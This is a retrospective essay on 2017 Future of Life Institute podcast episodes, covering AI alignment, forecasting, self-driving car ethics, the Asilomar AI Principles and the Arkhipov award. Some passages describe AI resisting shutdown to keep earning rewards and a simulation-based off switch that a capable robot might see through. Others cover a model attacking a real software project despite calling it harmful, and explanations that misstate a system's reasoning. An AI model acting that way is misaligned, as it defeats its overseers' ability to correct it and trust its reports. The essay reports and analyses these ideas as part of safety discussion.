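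Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech studied how people and AI systems can understand each other. He worried that people leave out whatever seems obvious when they give instructions, so a robot could do exactly what they asked and still cause trouble. In the Future of Life Institute's edited transcript, he proposes teaching machines these obvious things through stories, because writers put what they know about their society into their characters.

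Riedl's team asked many people online to describe the same everyday event, such as going to a restaurant or catching a plane. Software kept only the details that most of the stories shared. The researchers then put the system into new situations and watched for unwanted behaviour, without having told it which behaviour was unwanted. Riedl hoped to move on to whole libraries of books, where he expected villains and antiheroes to be a small minority.

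His idea of machine ethics was modest. He wanted machines to avoid conflict with the people around them and to learn different norms for different cultures. That avoids imposing one culture's values on everyone, but a robot that learned to fit in with a cruel household would be no better than the household. Language models have since learned a lot about everyday norms from text, much as he hoped, but they do not always follow them. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident* (2026), a model often answered that attacking a real person's software project would be harmful, but it attacked no less often when told that the target was real.

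Riedl also explained why a robot might resist being turned off. A learning robot collects small rewards for doing its task, and they stop when someone turns it off. A sufficiently capable robot could therefore learn to prevent that without fearing death or wishing people harm. Google researchers and their colleagues had changed the learning algorithm to make this less likely. In Riedl's alternative, the off switch disconnects the robot's sensors and motors from the world and connects them to a simulation, where the robot keeps working while its real body stands still. This works only if the robot can't tell the difference, and a robot clever enough to discover its off switch might also discover the simulation.

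His third project was to have machines explain their behavior in ordinary language. People talked aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, and a program learned to use their words in the same situations. Its explanation could be that it was waiting for a gap in the traffic, although its calculations were quite different. It also described a jump as hard when it had no trouble with it. Such explanations may put users at ease, but they don't reliably show why a robot failed, which Riedl said users would need to know, and they wouldn't help a defendant challenge a risk score.

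On creative work, Riedl expected "a long, hard climb" before anyone would trust AI to write a newspaper article or make music. He thought it would mainly help beginners, such as someone with an idea for a sequel to *Frozen* but no skill in animation. Beginners do now use AI to make pictures, songs and short films, but progress was faster than he expected, and AI now helps experts too. Scott Aaronson's *I've Been Drinking Wine in My Kitchen* (2026) describes a solution to a decades-old problem in computer science. The solution's human authors credited AI with the main ideas.

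### July: what makes a good forecast

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), also heavily edited, Conn asks how anyone can predict what AI will do. Aguirre had co-founded Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. Critch had been an algorithmic stock trader before he turned to AI safety. Aguirre listed four marks of a good prediction:

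1. It is specific, so that everyone can agree afterwards whether it came true.
2. It gives a probability. "It will rain" could mean 51 per cent or 90 per cent.
3. It is precise, with a probability as close to 0 or 100 per cent as the evidence allows.
4. It is calibrated, so that things predicted with 90 per cent confidence happen about 90 per cent of the time.

Critch replied that calibration is a property of the predictor. If someone is 90 per cent sure that John will be late and John is early, one miss doesn't show that they are badly calibrated. It would take a long series of predictions to show that.

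A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. The table compares sets of 100 yes-or-no forecasts using the Brier score, a standard measure. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

| Probability given to each event | Events that happen, out of 100 | Calibrated? | Brier score |
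|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 95% | 80 | No | 0.18 |
| 80% | 80 | Yes | 0.16 |

The first two forecasters are equally well calibrated, but only the first gives useful forecasts. The third resembles typical Metaculus users, who according to Aguirre were right about 80 per cent of the time when they gave a probability of 95 per cent. Once this pattern is known, a site can correct their 95 per cent forecasts to 80 per cent, as in the last row. Metaculus also gave more weight to people with good records. Even the plain median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than almost every individual's.

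Aguirre and Critch both distrusted surveys of experts. Aguirre knew a great deal about black holes, but he thought someone who had studied citation counts could better predict how many citations a paper on black holes would get. Critch said that very few people he knew had ever thought about the causes of human extinction for 30 minutes straight. He urged anyone who expects a certain kind of AI by a certain date to write down what the decade before would look like. For example, someone who expects the first human-level AI to come from a scanned brain in 2090 has to explain why the scanning technology and computers of 2080 had not already produced it some other way.

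Aguirre thought simple extrapolation would work fairly well for computing power, and suggested an eightfold improvement in five years. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold every year, or at least a thousandfold in five years. This growth came partly from better chips and partly from companies buying far more of them, so extrapolating from chip improvements alone would have greatly underestimated it.

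Critch blamed the bystander effect for the lack of attention to extinction. Researchers may assume that somebody would warn them if their work were dangerous, just as five friends can arrive at a potluck dinner without any food because each expected another to bring it. Small risks add up, as they do with nuclear war. If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one of them probably will. He therefore wanted everyone to be "a little bit worried". But he thought a careful look at AI timelines every few years was enough, because researchers who rethought them constantly would get nothing else done.

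### August: Tegmark's long view

Davey (2017) gives the full transcript of Conn's talk with Tegmark about his book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark thought people had so far managed technology by learning from mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire and seat belts after cars. With nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, he thought the first mistake might leave no chance to learn from it.

The central task was to align AI's goals with those of people. A machine would have to learn human goals, adopt them, and keep them as it became smarter, unlike children, who lose interest in Lego as they grow up. People would also have to agree on whose goals to use. Tegmark thought a machine's consciousness had no bearing on the danger from misaligned goals, since a person fleeing a heat-seeking missile doesn't care what it feels. Consciousness would matter for how people should treat machines and for whether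 a future populated only by machines would have any value.

As a first step, Tegmark wanted simple rules on which nearly everyone agrees, such as requiring an autopilot to refuse to fly into a mountain. He mentioned Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in the Alps in 2015. Conn had raised the same crash with Riedl, who assumed that people should have the final say over machines. Under Tegmark's rule they would not, and the rule is less simple than he suggested. A suicidal pilot can turn off the autopilot, so the software would have to overrule the pilot completely. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on false readings from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down against the pilots' efforts.

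If someone gave human-level AI only a 1 per cent chance, Tegmark's reply was that people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. The comparison shows why a small risk can justify action but not how much to spend, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and nobody has such figures for AI.

He didn't think the chance was small. In a poll at the Asilomar conference, researchers' median guess for human-level AI was some decades away. Many forecasts are now much shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI Researchers Debate What We Should Do Next* (2026), Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. That is 23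 years after the Asilomar poll, so a forecast that sounds cautious today gives about the same date as a typical one from 2017. By Critch's standard, one right or wrong prediction won't be enough to show which of these forecasters is well calibrated.

### Self-driving cars and the trolley problem

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Ethics, the Trolley Problem, and a Twitter Ghost Story* (2017), a heavily edited transcript, Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene and Iyad Rahwan of MIT discuss what the trolley problem means for self-driving cars. In the problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although that too would sacrifice one life for five. Greene used such cases to study moral thinking, much as vision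 researchers use flashing checkerboards.

Rahwan accepted that a self-driving car will hardly ever have to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one. But a driver who keeps away from a truck on the left may move closer to a cyclist on the right, which shifts a little risk from one person to another. Drivers do this constantly without thinking. Engineers have time to think about these choices, so they have a responsibility to do so. Conn wanted the car to protect whoever was most vulnerable. Greene answered that engineers would still have to decide how much protection to give, because few people would drive slowly behind a cyclist for ten minutes to avoid any risk at all.

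Rahwan proposed comparing different algorithms on the road and monitoring whom they harm. Regulators in several countries had banned bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some cars, after comparisons showed that they protected passengers but put pedestrians at greater risk. A similar trade-off in software could go unnoticed.

Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, criticized the trolley problem. In the edited transcript of the November episode, he called it "extremely convenient" for engineers and philosophers because it turns a political matter into a calculation. He wanted to know what kind of cities self-driving cars would create and who would benefit, and he wanted governments to take control. He also called Tempe, Arizona, where several companies were testing their cars, an easy case because it is sunny and "pedestrians behave themselves".

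Four months later an Uber test car in Tempe killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and that its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour, and relied on a human operator, who was looking away. The car faced no dilemma about whom to hit, which supports Stilgoe. But Uber had accepted more danger to pedestrians in return for a smoother ride, which is the kind of hidden value judgement Greene and Rahwan described.

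### Which risks come first

Greene took the idea of machines seizing control more seriously than some people, but doubted that anyone could say whether it would happen in his lifetime. He was confident that AI would displace a lot of workers, starting with truck drivers, and that politics would suffer. Rahwan's research suggested that small towns would have a harder time than big cities, where more jobs call for technical and social skills. Greene thought the solution depended on a government that shares the benefits fairly, and he feared the United States was moving away from one. AI seems to have affected office workers before truck drivers. Axios's *1m+ Missing Jobs* (2026) reports that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, possibly because of AI.

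Rahwan worried more about war. Leaders who send soldiers abroad have to face voters when those soldiers die, and he thought autonomous weapons would remove that restraint for the most advanced countries.

Andrew Maynard, who ran a risk research lab at Arizona State University, defined risk as a threat to anything people value, including their jobs and beliefs. According to the Future of Life Institute's machine-made transcript, he thought it made no sense to spend millions on a hypothetical superintelligence at the expense of problems such as biased algorithms. Stilgoe agreed, and added that scientists who assess a risk tend to describe it in ways that call for a technical solution, which in the debate on superintelligence was usually more AI, supplied by engineers. He preferred the campaign against autonomous weapons because it made demands of the people who control armies.

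Tegmark had argued in August that work on present AI problems and work on future ones help each other. He said that nobody will build a trustworthy superintelligence without first learning to build a laptop that doesn't crash, and that research on present problems trains the people who will need to solve the later ones. Goodfellow's work on fooling image recognition is a good example. But better engineering won't decide who should control the technology, so this doesn't address Stilgoe's objection. Hoes and Gilardi found in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Their experiments measured public concern, so they can't show whether research money is going to the wrong place.

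The guests also differed on how much to tell the public. Aguirre wondered what governments and companies would do if Metaculus showed a high probability of superintelligence within ten years. Critch advised anyone with a potentially dangerous discovery, including a forecast, to consult three trusted people before writing a blog post, then gradually consult more. Maynard had met technologists who were sure they could solve AI's problems without telling anyone, which he considered a mistake. He said most people hear about a new technology and get on with their lives, but get angry if they later find out that someone hid a danger from them. Critch's caution makes sense for something like the recipe for a virus, which nobody can take back. It is harder to defend for a forecast of superintelligence, because the people it would affect have a claim to hear about it while they can still influence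 the outcome.

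## The December review: the Asilomar Principles and the Arkhipov award

The Future of Life Institute's last episode of 2017, *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017), had no outside guests. Conn linked short statements from nine colleagues about what FLI had done that year and what it planned next. Nobody questioned anyone else's account, so the episode is a better guide to what the staff were proud of than to how much they had achieved.

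Tegmark opened with an argument connecting most of the year's subjects. He said the drama over Kim Jong Un, Donald Trump and nuclear weapons was closely connected to developments in AI, because both technologies are so powerful that people may not be wise enough to manage them well. He thought the same about biotechnology, and he wanted people to keep developing the wisdom they lacked.

The comparison explains why one small organisation worked on both technologies, but they need different remedies. Nine governments own nuclear weapons, and a treaty can name exactly what it forbids. AI is also a commercial product with many uses, and Tegmark hoped it would help create "a really awesome future". FLI backed a ban on nuclear weapons, but for AI it tried to get researchers to agree on principles.

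### How FLI drew up the Principles

The conference took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. More than 100 people attended, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drew up the list of principles. They read reports on the benefits and dangers of AI, collected opinions on how to manage it and looked for overlap. They then surveyed the attendees and revised the draft heavily before the conference.

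At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees which versions they supported, and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sets out the 23 that passed, in three groups. Five concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues. These six give an idea of the range:

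| No. | Name | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Race Avoidance | Teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
| 8 | Judicial Transparency | An autonomous system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent person can check |
| 18 | AI Arms Race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| 21 | Risks | Planning and precautions in proportion to the expected impact of a risk, especially a catastrophic or existential one |
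| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures for AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself |
| 23 | Common Good | Superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation |

Principle 8 applies to the risk scores that Jenkins had described in March. None of the 23 principles sets a deadline or a penalty, however, probably partly because of the 90 per cent rule. The attendees included leaders from the AI industry, and a demand specific enough to burden their companies could easily have lost a tenth of the votes.

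### What the signatories agreed to

Tegmark, Aguirre and Krakovna all chose the conference as a highlight of the year. Tegmark said the Principles had helped make AI safety research mainstream, including research on distant dangers. The Principles mention superintelligence, existential risk and recursive self-improvement, and more than a thousand AI researchers had signed them. He said nobody could now dismiss such concerns as coming only from people with "no clue about AI".

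Aguirre was often frustrated by the feeling that technology moves forward like a steamroller that nobody can steer. He was glad to see people deeply involved in AI think about what kind of world they wanted in ten or fifty years. Krakovna thought the Principles gave researchers and others common ground about what they were aiming for. She also valued the workshop alongside the conference, where FLI's grant winners presented their results, because it made the discussion of safety more concrete.

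Tegmark was largely right that the subject had become harder to ridicule. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as a California State Assembly analysis noted. But Conn's written interviews with attendees show that the signatures on the Principles reflected less agreement than Tegmark suggested.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and one of Tegmark's thousand researchers, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing. He endorsed the principle on catastrophic risks because he didn't see how anyone could disagree with it. Yet unlike Tegmark, he thought that worrying about existential risk distracted people from more urgent problems such as unemployment. He pointed out that AlphaGo could not hurt anyone,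 while a much less intelligent program had lost the trading company Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. He thought the immediate danger depended more on what a system had the power to do than on its intelligence.

Weld also complained that the principle on arms races had no "operational form". Each side in a race can say that it is only improving its own weapons and that the other should relax, and the principle has no rule for who must stop first.

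Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, had a similar difficulty with the word "commensurate" in the principle on risks. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he imagines a 0.000001 per cent chance of a danger that would kill everyone on Earth. Multiplying that by the 7.5 billion people then alive gives 75 expected deaths, which would hardly justify a worldwide effort. Counting, say, 100 trillion possible future people as well raises the figure to a million. Two people could therefore accept the principle but disagree completely about how much to spend, depending on whether they count future people.

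The philosopher Susan Schneider had no objection to the Principles but doubted that everyone would follow them. She told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that some organisations, including governments, might not be open or cooperative, since weapons programmes often depend on secrecy. When Conn raised the pressure on companies to be first with a product, Schneider called that a major concern too. She wanted regulators to check AI before it reached the market, as they do with drugs. But she didn't have "the slightest idea" how to get the Principles adopted everywhere, including in dictatorships.

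She also wished the list discussed whether machines might become conscious. It comes close only in the second principle, which includes the question of what legal and ethical status AI should have.

### From principles to action

In December Conn asked how FLI could get from principles that everyone agreed on to actions that everyone could support. FLI had hired Jessica Cussins, its new policy specialist, that autumn partly to help others put the Principles into practice, according to Kumar (2017), in *FLI October, 2017 Newsletter*. Cussins was encouraged by the growing number of initiatives on ethical AI around the world, but Aguirre said people were still only formulating policies and that "not that much action has been taken anywhere", apart from little bits of legislation.

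Aguirre took some hope from the Partnership on AI, a group that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and others had founded and that FLI had recently joined. At its first meeting, in October, he heard a lot of discussion about how to put values such as transparency and fairness into practice. But the companies that would have to change ran the group, so it could hardly force them to.

An earlier conference at Asilomar had led to enforceable rules. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes how biologists agreed in 1974 to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar to decide how to resume them safely. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. FLI could not enforce its principles this way, because private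 companies paid for much of the leading AI research. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, later warned that this kind of self-regulation would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

Richard Mallah announced a new round of FLI grants for 2018, for research that could be done now and would still be useful when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks, arrived. Tegmark said that near-term safety had attracted other funders since FLI's first grants three years earlier, but that there was "virtually no funding" for work on superintelligence. FLI later divided about $2 million among ten projects, a substantial commitment for an organisation of its size but tiny compared with what companies were spending to make AI more capable.

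The staff had also begun to work on how to define human values, a question that the Principles left open. Principle 10 says that highly autonomous AI should act in line with those values. Stefano Ermon of Stanford signed because the list seemed balanced, but he told Conn (2017), in *Stefano Ermon Interview*, that defining the values was the real challenge, since people from different cultures disagree about them.

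In December, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry helped organise a workshop on this in Long Beach, with philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers. Chita-Tegmark said they had to ask whose values to put into AI, who would take part in that decision and who would be left out. She also raised a danger that Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities because they leave too much of their thinking to machines. An AI system could cause this even if it did exactly what its users want.

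### Critics and later use

Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, Conn's guests in November, had criticised the Principles in The Guardian within weeks of the conference. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (2017), they called the Principles "good stuff" but "rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning that nobody could object to them. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Wisconsin, argued in SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the public has to trust a technological elite to follow the Principles, and to interpret the vague ones reasonably, unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work.

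Lin gave the best reply in his interview. Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already published their own principles, and he saw FLI's list as a "meta-analysis" that brought such efforts together. Such a list has to be general, and others can work out the details later. But he also said that if principles were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

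Blue and Hogan are much harsher. They call the Principles a harmful diversion from existing harms that helps the industry govern itself. Some of their evidence is strong. Only invited guests could shape the agenda, and several leading critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. The privacy principle covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them.

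Their claim that much of the conference was about ways to circumvent regulation is less convincing. One of the sessions they quote was about how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. FLI's later campaigns also fit poorly with the charge of serving the industry. In 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. Principle 23 had only set conditions for developing superintelligence.

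In its 2023 letter, FLI also quoted the Principle that people should plan for advanced AI with commensurate care and resources, and complained that this was not happening.

The California legislature has endorsed the Principles twice. It passed a resolution supporting them in 2018, which *Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018) lists among FLI's successes of the year. In 2023 an assembly member introduced another, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2023), with sponsors from both parties. It expressed support for the Principles as "guiding values", and *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (AGORA, 2023) lists it as enacted. Neither resolution required companies to do anything, which may have made them easier to pass.

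The Principles now have 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers. They had some influence on the many lists of principles that followed. But the companies are still racing, and Principle 22 has become more urgent now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. FLI is still working on Principle 18. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Two months later, governments in Geneva agreed only to keep talking.

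### The Future of Life Award

FLI also created a prize in 2017 for people who had acted heroically to protect humanity's future. The first Future of Life Award honoured Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had died in 1998. Tegmark presented the award and $50,000 to Arkhipov's daughter Elena and grandson Sergei in London on 27 October, 55 years to the day after the incident for which FLI honoured him.

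The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017) states that Arkhipov "single-handedly prevented nuclear war" during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It says his captain wanted to launch a nuclear weapon at American ships, and Arkhipov, who had a veto, said no. Conn told listeners that Arkhipov had stood up to his commander. The surviving accounts support part of this story, but they disagree about what happened and when.

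In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Four Soviet diesel submarines were heading there, each carrying a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. On 27 October American ships surrounded one of them, the B-59. Its batteries were almost flat, and it had been out of touch with Moscow.

The Americans dropped small explosives to signal the submarine to surface. They had told the Soviet government about this signal, but the submarine commanders later said they never received the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents. A press report republished by the Archive says the crew of one destroyer resented having to use practice charges and packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that they would explode next to the hull.

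Vadim Orlov, who led the B-59's radio interception team, gave the best-known account. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 60 degrees Celsius and men fainting one after another. After a particularly loud explosion, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered an officer to get the nuclear torpedo ready and shouted that war might already have started. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

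Other accounts place the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, writes that an American plane dropped flares over the B-59 so that it could take photographs. Savitsky took the flares for an attack, rushed down from the bridge and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. A signals officer then got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight. The delay gave Arkhipov, who was still on the bridge, time to see that the Americans were signalling an apology, and he called off the order.

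Peace News, which corrected its earlier version of the story, points out that both accounts could be true. Two other officers from the B-59 remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared while the submarine was under water, changing his mind, and giving the order again on the surface.

The National Security Archive (2022) notes that neither Orlov nor the two other officers saw the exchange on the bridge. Ryurik Ketov, who said the order never reached the torpedo officer, commanded a different submarine. Savitsky had died before the story became public.

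Arkhipov himself spoke about the incident at a conference in Moscow in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that the searchlights blinded the captain so badly that he could not give orders. When the captain could see again, it became clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov warned that the captain could easily have dived at once and taken the firing for an attack, but he claimed no credit for preventing it. He also resented the newspaper article that had revealed the story and thought it was part of a plot against the Soviet armed forces, so he had a reason to play down how close Savitsky had come.

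The veto is the most doubtful part of FLI's version. Svetlana Savranskaya, who runs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes, said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire. So Arkhipov may well have been able to block a launch, but neither his talk nor Orlov's recollections mention a vote or a veto. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that Plokhy, who gives the most detailed account so far, does not confirm the vote either. Arkhipov was also chief of staff of the submarine brigade and equal in rank to Savitsky, not a junior officer defying his commander.

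"Single-handedly" is also an overstatement. In Plokhy's account, the outcome also depended on a stuck searchlight and on Gary Slaughter, the American ensign who signalled the apology. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after consulting two officers.

The torpedo had an explosive power of about 10,000 tons of TNT and might have destroyed the surrounding ships. Plokhy thinks a launch would have left President Kennedy little choice but to respond with nuclear weapons, but Kennedy was trying hard to avoid a war, and nobody can know what he would have done. The evidence supports the more modest claim that Arkhipov probably helped to stop a frightened captain from using a nuclear weapon on the most dangerous day of the crisis.

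That is still a good reason for an award, and in some ways the messier story is more useful. It supports Wiblin's view that accidents are the main danger and that people need time to check what is happening. It is less reassuring about human control of weapons, because the order Arkhipov stopped also came from a person.

Chita-Tegmark's favourite moment of the year was a train journey from London to Cambridge with Elena and Sergei, who were on their way to a second event. They had brought family photographs from Moscow. On the back of one, Arkhipov had written that it was the most beautiful picture of him because there was no glint in his eyes. Chita-Tegmark thought it showed a man of pure concentration. Krakovna, who translated for the family on stage in London, remembered them talking about Arkhipov's dilemma and why the world still needs to be careful with nuclear weapons. Elena said her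 father never considered himself a hero and believed he had only done what he had to do, which fits how he spoke in 1997.

The award has since gone to Stanislav Petrov, another Soviet officer, who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. It has also gone to people who worked to ban biological weapons, eradicate smallpox, and protect the ozone layer, and to people who helped discover nuclear winter, made films about nuclear war, or helped lay the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety. Brian Toon, Conn's guest in April, was among those honored for the discovery of nuclear winter.
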